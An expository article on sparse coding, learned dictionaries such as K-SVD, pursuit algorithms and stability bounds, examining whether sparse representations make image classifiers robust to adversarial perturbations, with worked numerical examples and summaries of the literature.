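# Sparse coding and learned dictionaries as a source of robustness in neural networks

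## Sparse codes, dictionaries and small perturbations

Sparse coding describes data as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set. The data can be an image patch, a stretch of sound or the internal state of a neural network, and the description is the list of weights, most of which are zero. Engineers developed the method to compress signals and remove noise from them. Machine learning researchers later took it up because neural networks that classify images make mistakes when someone changes the input by an amount too small to see, and a description that uses few patterns might be harder to disturb.

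The model is x ≈ Dz. The input x is a list of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image patch. The dictionary D is a matrix whose columns, called atoms, are patterns of n numbers scaled to unit Euclidean length. The sparse code z holds one coefficient per atom. Only k of the coefficients are nonzero, and their atoms form the support of the code.

The two-dimensional input x = (3, 4) can be represented in many ways using the three atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The code z = (3, 4, 0) reproduces x exactly with two atoms, and z = (0, 0, 5) does so with one. Because the three atoms are linearly dependent, there are infinitely many such codes, given by (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) for any number t. A dictionary with more atoms than input dimensions is called overcomplete, and it is used because it allows this choice of codes. Mallat (2009), in *Redundant Dictionaries and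 Pursuit Algorithms*, compared such dictionaries with natural languages, which also have more words than they need.

More than one code represents x exactly, so a method is needed to choose among them. The standard choice is the exact code whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, which here is (1.5, 2, 2.5). It uses all three atoms, although one would be enough. A pursuit is any algorithm that takes x and D and looks for a sparse code instead.

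### Two ways to pose the problem

The direct formulation asks for the fewest non-zeros:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to x = Dz,

where ‖z‖₀ counts the non-zero coefficients. With noisy data one allows a small reconstruction error in place of equality. The trouble is the search over supports. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, described the problem of finding the best such expansion as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large instances. Elad (2015), in *Sparse & Redundant Representation Modeling of Images*, put a figure on exhaustive search: with 1,000 atoms, a support of 10 and one nanosecond per candidate support, it would take about eight million years.

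The second formulation replaces the count by the sum of absolute coefficients, ‖z‖₁, and trades it against the error:

minimise ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

This is the form of basis pursuit that statisticians call the Lasso. Increasing the penalty λ on the coefficients gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and standard software can find it. Penalising the sum of absolute values also tends to make some coefficients exactly zero. In the example, this sum equals 7 − 0.4t as t runs from 0 to 5 and rises afterwards, so the exact code with the smallest sum is (0, 0, 5), which is also the sparsest. With λ = 1, the Lasso returns (0, 0, 4), which uses the right atom but shrinks its coefficient by λ.

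Chen and Donoho (1995), in *Examples of basis pursuit*, presented the noise-free version of this principle. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, a reprint of their 1998 article, gave the full account, including the trade-off for noisy data. Their largest linear programs, for signals of 8,192 samples, had 212,992 variables, and they credited recent advances in optimisation with making these solvable.

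Surprisingly, the convex problem can solve the combinatorial one, under conditions that depend on how similar the atoms are. The usual measure of similarity is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, reviewed the basic result: if x has an exact code with k < ½(1 + 1/μ), then no other code is as sparse, and basis pursuit finds it. The example has μ = 0.8, from d₂ and d₃, so the guarantee covers only k = 1. Realistic dictionaries do only somewhat better. For a dictionary that joins two orthogonal bases of a 64-dimensional space, μ is at least 1/8, so the guarantee covers at most four atoms. Elad calls the bound too pessimistic because average performance is much better than the worst case it covers, but the worst case is the relevant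 one for robustness to an attacker.

### Computing a code

Mallat and Zhang (1993) introduced matching pursuit, the simplest pursuit, in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*. The algorithm starts with an empty code and a residual equal to x. In each round, it computes the inner product of the residual with every atom and picks the atom whose inner product has the largest absolute value. It adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the same multiple of the atom from the residual. It stops when the residual is small or k atoms are in use. For x = (3, 4), the three inner products are 3, 4 and 5, so the algorithm picks d₃ with coefficient 5 and finishes in one round. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad's orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the coefficients chosen so far by least squares after adding each atom, which leaves the residual perpendicular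 to every atom in use. It recovers the sparsest exact code under the same coherence condition as basis pursuit.

When that condition does not hold, a greedy algorithm can choose the wrong atoms. Chen and colleagues built a signal from two sinusoids of nearly equal frequency. Matching pursuit first selected a frequency between the two and used its later steps to correct the error, while basis pursuit separated the two sinusoids. In a more contrived example, ten of 1,024 atoms were enough to represent the signal exactly, but orthogonal matching pursuit selected all 1,014 others before any of the ten.

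Iterative soft thresholding solves the Lasso problem by small steps. Soft thresholding moves a number towards zero by a fixed amount τ and sets it to zero if its absolute value is below τ. One pass of the algorithm is

z ← S(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L), with threshold τ = λ/L.

Each pass computes the residual, correlates it with all atoms, adds 1/L times the correlations to the current code, and soft-thresholds the result. The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps from overshooting. In the example, L = 2. With λ = 1 and starting from zero, the first pass gives (1, 1.5, 2) and the second gives (0.9, 1.45, 2.1). The first two coefficients keep falling to zero, and the third rises to 4. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2008), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved that this kind of iteration converges.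 (They leave out the factor ½ in the error term, so their threshold is half the penalty.) Each pass consists of matrix multiplications and a threshold on every entry, operations that also make up the layers of a neural network.

The discussion so far assumes that the dictionary is given. Mathematicians designed the early dictionaries, using sinusoids, wavelets, or both. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned one from data instead. They took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and minimised reconstruction error plus a sparseness cost. To do this, they adjusted the code for each patch and, more slowly, the 192 patterns that all patches shared. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns had become small oriented edges at various scales. They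 looked much like the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. The result attracted neuroscientists to sparse coding. It is evidence about efficient description, not about robustness, which Olshausen and Field did not test. Later algorithms such as K-SVD made dictionary learning a routine engineering tool.

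### Perturbations that an attacker chooses

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, no larger than a stated size ε, chosen to make a model err. The ℓ2 norm measures the size of the change by its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm measures it by the largest change to any single coordinate. The same perturbation can be small in the ℓ∞ norm but large in the ℓ2 norm. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested many defences at an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 8 grey levels in 256. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. A theorem about small ℓ2 perturbations may therefore be of little use against an ℓ∞ attack that no viewer would notice.

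In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which computes how the model's loss changes with each input value, moves the input a little in the direction that raises the loss, brings the perturbation back within the permitted size, and repeats. A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target's architecture or weights. The attacker computes the perturbation on their own model and tries it on the target, which often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

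An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Standard white-box attacks are not a sufficient test, because they rely on gradients that the defence may have broken. This problem is called gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attacker, but inputs that fool it still lie close by. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

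They also listed signs of gradient masking. Masking is likely if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, or if random search finds errors that gradient methods miss. Other signs are an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time with no limit on perturbation size, and a success rate that stays flat as ε grows.

Athalye and colleagues identified non-differentiable steps and long chains of computation as causes of gradients that are useless to an attacker. Sparse coding can involve both, because picking the k best atoms is discontinuous and a pursuit that runs for many passes is in effect a very deep network. Athalye and colleagues also showed that when a defence replaces x with a cleaned-up version close to x, the attacker can get around the problem by running the defence unchanged but treating it as the identity function when computing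 gradients. A sparse reconstruction Dz is close to x by design, so a defence that passes Dz to an ordinary classifier is open to the same attack.

Adversarial training is the standard empirical defence. At each training step, the developer searches for the perturbation within ε that most raises the loss on each example, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in this defence, but its protection is partial. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.031, while their undefended network reached 95% on clean images.

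A certified radius is a perturbation size, computed for a given input, below which the predicted label provably cannot change. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius in the chosen norm, not just those that have been tried. The certified radius is often smaller than the true radius within which the label stays the same.

The word "sparse" has several meanings in this literature. Activation sparsity, the subject here, means that few units or atoms are active for any one input, and different inputs may activate different ones. Weight sparsity means that few of a network's connections are non-zero, usually as a result of pruning. The same connections are then missing for every input, and all the remaining units may still be active. Some attacks also use sparse perturbations, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Results about pruned networks or few-pixel attacks do not apply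 to sparse codes without further argument.

### Fewer directions, and a choice that can flip

The hope that sparse codes can serve as a defence comes from their use in removing noise. Elad's core idea is that a few atoms can combine into the true signal but cannot fit the noise well, so coding in effect projects the noise onto a space of few dimensions. If the code uses a fixed set of four atoms in a 64-dimensional space, the projection keeps on average one sixteenth of the squared length of random noise. Limiting the code to a few atoms leaves fewer directions in which a perturbation can act.

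In the small example, restricting the code to one atom gives x = (3, 4) the code (0, 0, 5). In the best case, a small perturbation moves x at right angles to d₃, towards d₂. The coefficient of d₃ then remains exactly 5 and the code does not change. But an attacker who knows the dictionary can perturb x along d₃ instead, and the whole perturbation then passes into the code. Against such an attacker, reducing the directions from 64 to four helps much less than the average for random noise suggests.

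A second worry is that the choice of atoms can itself change. If the input is pushed further towards d₂, it becomes equally close in angle to both atoms at a distance of about 1.67. Just beyond that point, the one-atom code jumps from (0, 0, 5) to (0, 5, 0). An arbitrarily small change of input at the boundary therefore moves the code by about 7, more than the length of the input, and a classifier that uses the code receives an entirely different description. Olshausen and Field (1997) noted the underlying cause in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the input, which makes the map from input to code nonlinear. Davis and colleagues went further for the greedy case and described matching pursuits as chaotic maps.

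The Lasso code changes more gradually. With λ = 1, it stays at (0, 0, 4) until the push reaches a third of a unit, and then d₂ enters with a coefficient that grows continuously from zero. From there to the point where the one-atom code jumped, the Lasso code moves about 2.1 times as far as the input. Its support changes sooner than the one-atom code's, but the change does less harm. The factor of 2.1 comes from the similarity between d₂ and d₃, and it would grow without limit if the two atoms approached each other. Whether a sparse code resists small perturbations therefore depends on the dictionary, the pursuit and how close the input is to a change of support. The stability theorems state these dependences as explicit conditions.

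## Learning a dictionary with K-SVD and using it against noise

Olshausen and Field adjusted their dictionary in small steps over hundreds of thousands of presentations. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, described a method that takes larger steps. The K in the name is the number of atoms, and SVD stands for singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation that computes each new atom. Given N training examples, the method looks for one dictionary and N codes that minimise the total squared error

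‖x₁ − Dz₁‖₂² + … + ‖x_N − Dz_N‖₂², with at most k non-zeros in each code.

The algorithm alternates between two stages. In the first, it holds the dictionary fixed and computes a code for every example. Any pursuit that can return k non-zeros will do, and Aharon and colleagues mostly used orthogonal matching pursuit because it is fast. In the second stage, the algorithm goes through the atoms one at a time and does the following for each:

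1. It collects the examples whose codes use the atom.
2. From each of these examples, it subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. The residuals that remain are what this atom has to explain, and they form the columns of a matrix E.
3. It finds the unit vector d and the list of coefficients c for which the product dcᵀ is closest to E in squared error. Such a product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector. The singular value decomposition of E gives the best one directly.
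4. It replaces the old atom by d and the old coefficients by c, then moves on to the next atom.

In a small case, the dictionary has two atoms, d₁ = (0, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1), and there are three examples. The example x₁ = (3, 4, 2) has the code (4, 2), x₂ = (0, 5, 0) has the code (5, 0), and x₃ = (1, 0, 6) has the code (0, 6). The total squared error is 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. To update d₁, the algorithm uses only x₁ and x₂, because x₃ does not use d₁. Subtracting 2d₂ from x₁ leaves (3, 4, 0), and x₂ stays as it is. The new d₁ is the best single direction for these two residuals, (1, 3, 0)/√10, or about (0.32, 0.95, 0), with a coefficient of about 4.74 for each. The error on the two examples falls from 9 to 5, and the total falls to 6.

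The update leaves out x₃ to keep the codes sparse. If E had included it, the best fit would have given d₁ a non-zero coefficient in the code of x₃ too, and with thousands of examples the codes would soon fill with non-zero entries. With this restriction, the second stage can remove an atom from a code but never add one. The next coding stage can add atoms, and the code of x₃ can now include d₁ because the new atom overlaps slightly with x₃'s first coordinate.

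K-means, the standard algorithm for sorting data into clusters, is a special case of K-SVD. It assigns each example to the nearest of K centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its examples. The centres are the atoms, and each code has one non-zero coefficient (k = 1), which must equal 1. No other atoms contribute to an example, so E holds the examples themselves. Because the coefficients are fixed at 1, the atom that fits E best is the mean of its columns, and it no longer has unit length. For the two residuals above, the mean is (1.5, 4.5, 0). Here it points in the same direction as the K-SVD atom because the residuals are equally long.

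An earlier method by Engan and colleagues, the method of optimal directions, also alternated between coding and updating the dictionary, but it held all the codes fixed while it computed the new dictionary. K-SVD updates each atom together with its coefficients, so later atoms in the sweep are updated using current residuals. When Aharon and colleagues updated all atoms in parallel from the same old codes, the algorithm typically needed more than four times as many iterations and produced a worse dictionary.

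If the pursuit always found the best k-atom code, neither stage of K-SVD could increase the total error, and Aharon and colleagues conclude that the algorithm would then converge to a local minimum. Real pursuits sometimes miss the best code, so a coding stage can increase the total error. Keeping an example's old support whenever it gives a smaller error than the new one prevents this, although Aharon and colleagues never needed to do so in their experiments. K-SVD is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum, and a different starting dictionary may lead to a different result.

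Two rules help K-SVD escape poor local minima. It replaces an atom that few examples use with the example that the dictionary currently represents worst, and it does the same with one of any two atoms that have become too similar. The stability of a code depends on mutual coherence, and the second rule is the only part of K-SVD that acts on it. The objective favors accurate reconstruction with few atoms, and two similar atoms may work well for that.

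### Tests on known dictionaries and on faces

Aharon and colleagues tested whether K-SVD recovers the right atoms by running it on signals made from a known dictionary. The dictionary had 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions, and each of the 1,500 signals was a random combination of three atoms plus noise. They ran K-SVD for up to 80 iterations and counted an atom as recovered if some learned atom lay within about 8 degrees of it. They repeated the test 50 times at each of four noise levels and compared K-SVD with the method of optimal directions and with a Bayesian method by Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues. The Bayesian method's recovery rate came closer to K-SVD's when they used a smaller dictionary and ran the method longer.

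Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, tested K-SVD in a different setting, with 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 signals, each a combination of seven atoms. K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the atoms when the signal had at least 100 times the energy of the noise. These tests show that the search works when the sparse model is exactly true. Natural images have no known true dictionary, so a dictionary learned from them can only be judged by how useful it is.

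For images, Aharon and colleagues trained a dictionary of 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from photographs of faces, with up to ten atoms per patch. They compared it with two designed dictionaries of the same size, one of Haar wavelets, which are simple step patterns, and one of cosine waves. The test image was a face left out of the training set. In the first experiment, they deleted random pixels and filled them in from a code computed on the remaining ones. With half the pixels missing, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 7 grey levels out of 255 with the learned dictionary, 10 with the cosines and 18 with the wavelets. With 70% missing, the errors were about 14, 16 and 25.

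The second experiment measured compression. At about 0.7 bits per pixel, the learned dictionary gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.2 decibels, against 32.4 for the cosines. This ratio is a logarithmic measure of mean squared error on which higher is better, and a gain of 1.8 decibels means about a third less squared error. Both experiments used a single face and a dictionary trained on faces, and the team presented them as a proof of concept. Reconstructing missing pixels is an easy form of robustness, because the algorithm knew which pixels were missing and ignored them.

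### Removing random noise

Elad and Aharon (2006), in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, adapted K-SVD to remove noise from whole photographs. The noise was Gaussian and independent across pixels, with a known standard deviation σ. K-SVD becomes too slow and needs too much memory on signals with more than a few hundred dimensions, so the method works on overlapping 8 × 8 pixel patches, one starting at every pixel position.

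For each patch, orthogonal matching pursuit adds atoms until the remaining error falls to 1.15σ per pixel, about the size of the expected noise. The reconstruction Dz then replaces the patch. Patches needed about one to three atoms on average, depending on the noise level. Each pixel away from the border lies in 64 patches, and its final value is a weighted average of the 64 reconstructions, each with weight 1, and the original noisy value, with weight 30/σ. At σ = 20 grey levels, the noisy value has a weight of 1.5 and the reconstructions have a total weight of 64.

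Elad and Aharon compared three dictionaries of 256 atoms. The first consisted of designed cosine patterns, the second was learned by K-SVD from 100,000 patches of unrelated clean photographs, and the third was learned by K-SVD from patches of the noisy image. Training on noisy data works because structure such as edges and textures recurs across patches, while independent noise has no consistent pattern.

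Averaged over the test images at all but the strongest noise levels, the dictionary learned from the noisy image reached 34.86 decibels, compared with 34.45 for the cosine dictionary and 34.62 for a leading wavelet method by Portilla and colleagues. The dictionary learned from clean photographs did about as well as the cosine dictionary. Adapting the dictionary to the image helped by only a few tenths of a decibel, and under strong noise the method fell behind Portilla's. The number of atoms mattered even less, with an increase from 64 to 512 improving the result on one test image by at most 0.16 decibels. Most of the noise reduction thus came from coding each patch with few atoms and averaging the overlapping patches, which any reasonable dictionary allows.

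In an example that Elad gives, an image with noise of σ = 20 improves from about 22.1 decibels to 30.8 after cleaning, so the method removed almost seven eighths of the squared error.

A short calculation shows why coding a patch with few atoms removes so much noise. Suppose that the k atoms in the code are fixed in advance and linearly independent, and let P be the matrix that projects orthogonally onto their span. If the noise has n independent coordinates with variance σ², its expected squared length is nσ². Projection reduces this to kσ², because the expected squared length becomes σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which is k. The code therefore keeps a fraction k/n of the noise energy, which is less than 5% for three atoms and 64 pixels. The image content survives if the three atoms describe it well.

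The calculation needs some correction before it applies to a real pursuit algorithm. In *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009) considered an oracle estimator, which is given the correct support and only computes the coefficients. Its expected squared error in the code is exactly kσ² if the atoms are perpendicular. Overlapping atoms raise the error, but to no more than 1.5kσ² as long as k is below 1/(3μ), where μ is the mutual coherence.

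Unlike the oracle, a real pursuit has to find the support from the noisy data, and it may pick an atom because the noise happens to align with it. This becomes more likely as the number of atoms, m, grows. Ben-Haim and colleagues proved that the errors of basis pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and thresholding are at most the oracle's error multiplied by a constant times log m. The logarithmic factor is unavoidable when the support is unknown. The bounds hold with high probability under conditions on the sparsity and, for the two greedy methods (orthogonal matching pursuit and thresholding), on the sizes of the coefficients.

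### Noise that points along the atoms

All of this depends on the noise being random. An attacker can choose w inside the span of the active atoms, so that Pw = w and the projection removes nothing. Ben-Haim and colleagues pointed out that even the oracle, which has the best information any method could have, cannot guarantee an error smaller than the order of ε, the length of the perturbation. They concluded that no known algorithm can guarantee any denoising against such noise. They considered the adversarial case too pessimistic for many practical situations and went on to study random noise. Assuming random noise is reasonable for a camera sensor but not for a classifier under attack.

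The same calculation gives the size of the attacker's advantage. With k atoms in n dimensions, random noise of length ε typically leaves a perturbation of length ε√(k/n) in the reconstruction, while noise chosen by the attacker leaves one of length ε. For four atoms in 64 dimensions, the attacker's perturbation is therefore four times as long.

The projection can still help against an attacker, because the perturbation also has to change the classifier's decision. Consider a linear classifier whose score is the inner product of the input with a weight vector v. A perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε‖v‖₂ without the projection and ε‖Pv‖₂ with it. If v has no particular relation to the active atoms, ‖Pv‖₂ is about √(k/n) times ‖v‖₂, so the projection weakens the best attack by a factor of four in the example. If v lies in the span of the active atoms, the projection has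 no effect.

A classifier trained on sparse reconstructions is probably closer to the second case, because the atoms describe how its training data vary. The calculation also assumes a fixed support, but an attacker may change the input so that the pursuit picks different atoms.

Learning the dictionary from the input itself gives an attacker another weakness to exploit. K-SVD removes independent noise because no pattern in it recurs. But if an attacker added the same faint pattern to every patch, K-SVD could not distinguish it from a real texture. Elad and Aharon did not design or test their method for this situation.

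### Recognising faces under occlusion

In the missing-pixel experiment, the algorithm was given the location of the damage. Wright, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, used sparse codes to identify people from photographs in which an unknown part of the face was covered or corrupted. They used the training photographs themselves as the dictionary's atoms, several for each person and scaled to unit length, so the dictionary required no learning. They assumed that a combination of a person's training photographs can approximate a new frontal photograph of that person, so only a few of the photographs in the whole database should be needed.

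To deal with damage, the model adds an error term e with one entry per pixel:

minimise ‖z‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to x = Dz + e.

This is basis pursuit with a dictionary enlarged by one atom for each pixel. If sunglasses cover the eyes, the entries of e for those pixels can become large and absorb the difference, while z describes the rest of the face. The classifier then subtracts e from the image. For each person, it reconstructs the face using only the coefficients for that person's photographs and measures the remaining error. It chooses the person with the smallest error.

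The method tolerates gross errors because it penalises the absolute values of e. Suppose there is only one training face, its pixels all have the same value, and five pixels of the test image suggest coefficients of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 for it, the last because of damage. Minimising the sum of squared errors gives the mean, 4, so one bad pixel spoils the result. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the median, 2, and assigns the whole discrepancy to the damaged pixel.

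The classifier worked well on faces with randomly corrupted pixels or a small block placed over them. It was less reliable with sunglasses and scarves, which cover a large connected area. Extensive damage also makes the code denser, and the coefficients no longer clearly indicate one person. Connected damage is probably harder to handle than scattered damage because faces are smooth images, so a combination of other people's faces can imitate part of a smooth scarf but not isolated random pixels. Later researchers improved the results by assuming that damaged pixels tend to be neighbours.

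None of this damage came from an attacker who knew the classifier. The error term e handles large changes to a few pixels, which make it sparse. It offers little protection against attacks on neural networks, which usually change nearly every pixel a little, as an ℓ∞ attack does. For example, if the values suggested by all five pixels above rise by half a unit, the median moves from 2 to 2.5, just as the mean moves from 4 to 4.5.

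### Was sparsity the cause?

Several groups soon questioned whether sparse codes explained the success of such classifiers. *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit, 2011) compared object recognition with and without a sparsity constraint, in a shallow system built from interchangeable parts, using both standard filters and filters learned without labels. The constraint did not improve recognition on CIFAR-10 or on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories. In a follow-up, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014) confirmed the result for features from convolutional filters, but found that sparsity did help when they artificially introduced redundancy. They concluded that the heavy computation needed to find a sparse code is often not worthwhile. They measured accuracy on ordinary images, so their results weaken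 the claim that sparse codes improve classification but do not show whether sparse codes withstand perturbations better.

Two papers from 2011 criticised the face classifier. Zhang, Yang and Feng, in *Sparse Representation or Collaborative Representation: Which Helps Face Recognition?*, still coded a face over everyone's photographs together but replaced the sum of absolute coefficients with a sum of squares. Their codes were not sparse, yet the classifier was about as accurate and much faster. They attributed the original's success to competition among everyone's photographs to represent the test image. Shi and colleagues, in *Is Face Recognition Really a Compressive Sensing Problem?*, argued that face data do not satisfy the sparsity assumption, and reported that a simple least-squares method was more accurate and more robust on two standard face databases.

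Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011) replied in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, defending the approach and discussing sparse representation together with sparse error correction. The model contains a sparse code z and a sparse error e, and the critics' strongest evidence concerns z. One can give up the sparsity of z and still keep the absolute-value penalty on e, which handles gross damage. The dispute thus weakens the face classifier as evidence that a sparse description of the input brings robustness, because the classifier's tolerance of damaged pixels may come mainly from a sparse description of the damage.

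### Dictionaries trained to classify

K-SVD selects atoms that reconstruct the data, but a dictionary can reconstruct well while discarding the small differences that separate two classes. *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning for Image Analysis*, a tutorial by Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2010), presents one remedy, which is to learn a separate dictionary for each class with a discriminative cost. Training then favours dictionaries that reconstruct their own class well and the other class badly, and the reconstruction errors are used to classify a new input.

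Mairal and co-authors brought dictionary learning closer to neural network training in two ways. K-SVD has to code all the examples before it changes any atom. Their online dictionary learning codes one example or a small batch at a time and then updates the dictionary from running totals, so it can handle datasets too large for repeated passes. Their task-driven dictionary learning feeds the sparse code to a classifier and trains the dictionary and classifier together to reduce classification errors. Sparse autoencoders, a later form of dictionary learning, are similarly trained in small batches on a network's internal activations.

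Task-driven training requires the derivative of the code with respect to the dictionary, which is not obvious because the code is itself the result of an optimisation. For the Lasso, however, the code has a simple formula as long as its support does not change. Let D_S be the matrix of the active atoms and s the list of the signs of their coefficients. If the active atoms are linearly independent, the non-zero coefficients are

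z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λs).

One can differentiate this with respect to the atoms and pass the classifier's error back to them, as in an ordinary network layer.

A white-box attack on such a classifier can use the same formula to compute exact gradients until the support changes, because the formula's derivative with respect to the input is the matrix (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ. This matrix also determines how much a perturbation can change the code. At worst, it multiplies the perturbation's size by one divided by the smallest singular value of D_S, a factor that grows as the active atoms become more alike. The factor is 1 for two perpendicular atoms and about 2.2 for two atoms with an inner product of 0.8. Training a dictionary for accurate reconstruction or accurate classification of clean data does not directly penalize a large factor.

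## When a small perturbation leaves the sparse code almost unchanged

The smallest singular value of D_S limits how far a perturbation can move the Lasso code only while the support stays fixed. A guarantee against an attacker has to cover every support the pursuit might pick. The stability theorems do this by assuming limits on how much the atoms overlap and how many of them a code may use.

### Measures of overlap

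The mutual coherence μ is easy to compute, but it reflects only the most similar pair of atoms. Tropp's Babel function B(s) accounts for a whole group. It is the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and s others. In the three-atom example, μ = 0.8 and B(2) = 1.4, because d₃ has inner products of 0.6 and 0.8 with the other two.

The restricted isometry constant δ_k measures the overlap of k atoms most directly. It is the smallest number for which

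(1 − δ_k)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖₂²

holds for every code z with at most k non-zeros. Stability depends on the left-hand inequality. If D could shrink the difference between two codes to almost nothing, those codes would describe nearly the same input, and a small perturbation could replace one with the other.

Computing δ_k exactly means checking every set of k atoms, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. The other two measures give an upper limit:

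δ_k ≤ B(k − 1) ≤ (k − 1)μ.

The matrix of inner products between any k atoms has ones on the diagonal, and the absolute values of the other entries in each row add up to at most B(k − 1). By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue therefore lies within B(k − 1) of 1. These eigenvalues determine how far D can stretch or shrink a code that uses only those atoms.

The Babel function is worth the extra effort when a few atoms are unusually similar. Suppose all inner products in a dictionary are at most 0.11, except one, which is 0.5. Coherence gives δ₄ ≤ 1.5, which is useless because the left-hand inequality needs a constant below 1. The Babel function gives δ₄ ≤ 0.5 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.72.

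### Two codes that fit the same input

Suppose that a clean input is exactly x = Dz, where z has at most k non-zeros. An attacker adds a perturbation w of length at most ε. A pursuit then finds another code z′ with at most k non-zeros that fits the perturbed input to within ε. The distance between the two codes follows in three steps:

1. Both reconstructions, Dz and Dz′, lie within ε of x + w, so they lie within 2ε of each other.
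2. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zeros, because each code contributes at most k.
3. The isometry constant for 2k non-zeros therefore applies, and (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖z − z′‖₂² ≤ 4ε².

Taking the square root gives

‖z − z′‖₂ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) ≤ 2ε/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved stability results of this kind in terms of coherence. The last expression is finite when k < ½(1 + 1/μ), which is also the condition that makes an exact sparse code unique.

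Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, used a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054. For k = 4, the constant δ₈ is at most 7 × 0.054 = 0.378, so the code moves by at most about 2.5ε. The condition allows k up to 9, but at k = 9 the bound is about 7ε.

This argument holds for any perturbation of length ε, including one that points along the atoms. But it assumes that x = Dz exactly, and a sparse code for a photograph always leaves some reconstruction error r. The clean code therefore fits the perturbed input only to within r + ε. If the pursuit allows the same error, the bound becomes 2(r + ε)/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). With r = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, this is seven times the bound for an exactly sparse input, and it does not fall to zero as ε does.

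### Guarantees for pursuits that one can run

The basic bound takes for granted that a pursuit finds a suitable code z′, and finding the sparsest one is NP-hard. Orthogonal matching pursuit comes with its own guarantee. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, review the condition under which it finds the true support in k rounds:

k < ½(1 + 1/μ) − ε/(μ z_min),

where z_min is the smallest absolute value among the non-zero coefficients of the true code. For the dictionary with coherence 0.054 and k = 4, every non-zero coefficient must exceed about 3.2ε. Once the support is right, only the fixed-support error remains, and it is at most ε/√(1 − (k − 1)μ), or about 1.09ε. The guarantee is strong, but it fails for any input with a small coefficient, since the attacker can hide that coefficient or imitate it with another atom.

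Basis pursuit in its Lasso form needs no minimum coefficient. Tropp (2006) analysed it in *Just Relax*, and Papyan and colleagues proved a version for convolutional dictionaries, whose atoms are small patterns shifted to every position in a signal. For an ordinary dictionary, the conditions are

k ≤ ⅓(1 + 1/μ) and λ = 4ε.

The Lasso code of the perturbed input is then unique and uses no atom outside the true support. Each of its coefficients differs from the true one by less than 7.5ε, so the code includes every atom whose true coefficient is larger than 7.5ε.

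The 7.5ε is an ℓ∞ bound, which means it limits the error in each coefficient. Papyan and colleagues state it in this norm, as do Sulam and colleagues, who credit Tropp. Up to k coefficients may be wrong at once, so the Euclidean length of the whole error can be as large as 7.5ε√k. For k = 4 that is 15ε, twice what a reader would expect after mistaking the bound for a Euclidean one.

A short calculation shows where the number comes from. On the true support S, the formula for the Lasso code gives an error of

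(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀw − λs).

The atoms have unit length, so each entry of D_Sᵀw is at most ε in absolute value. Each entry of λs is at most 4ε, so the two terms together contribute at most 5ε to each entry. The condition on k ensures that the inverse matrix enlarges the largest entry by a factor of less than 1.5, so each entry of the result is less than 1.5 × 5ε = 7.5ε.

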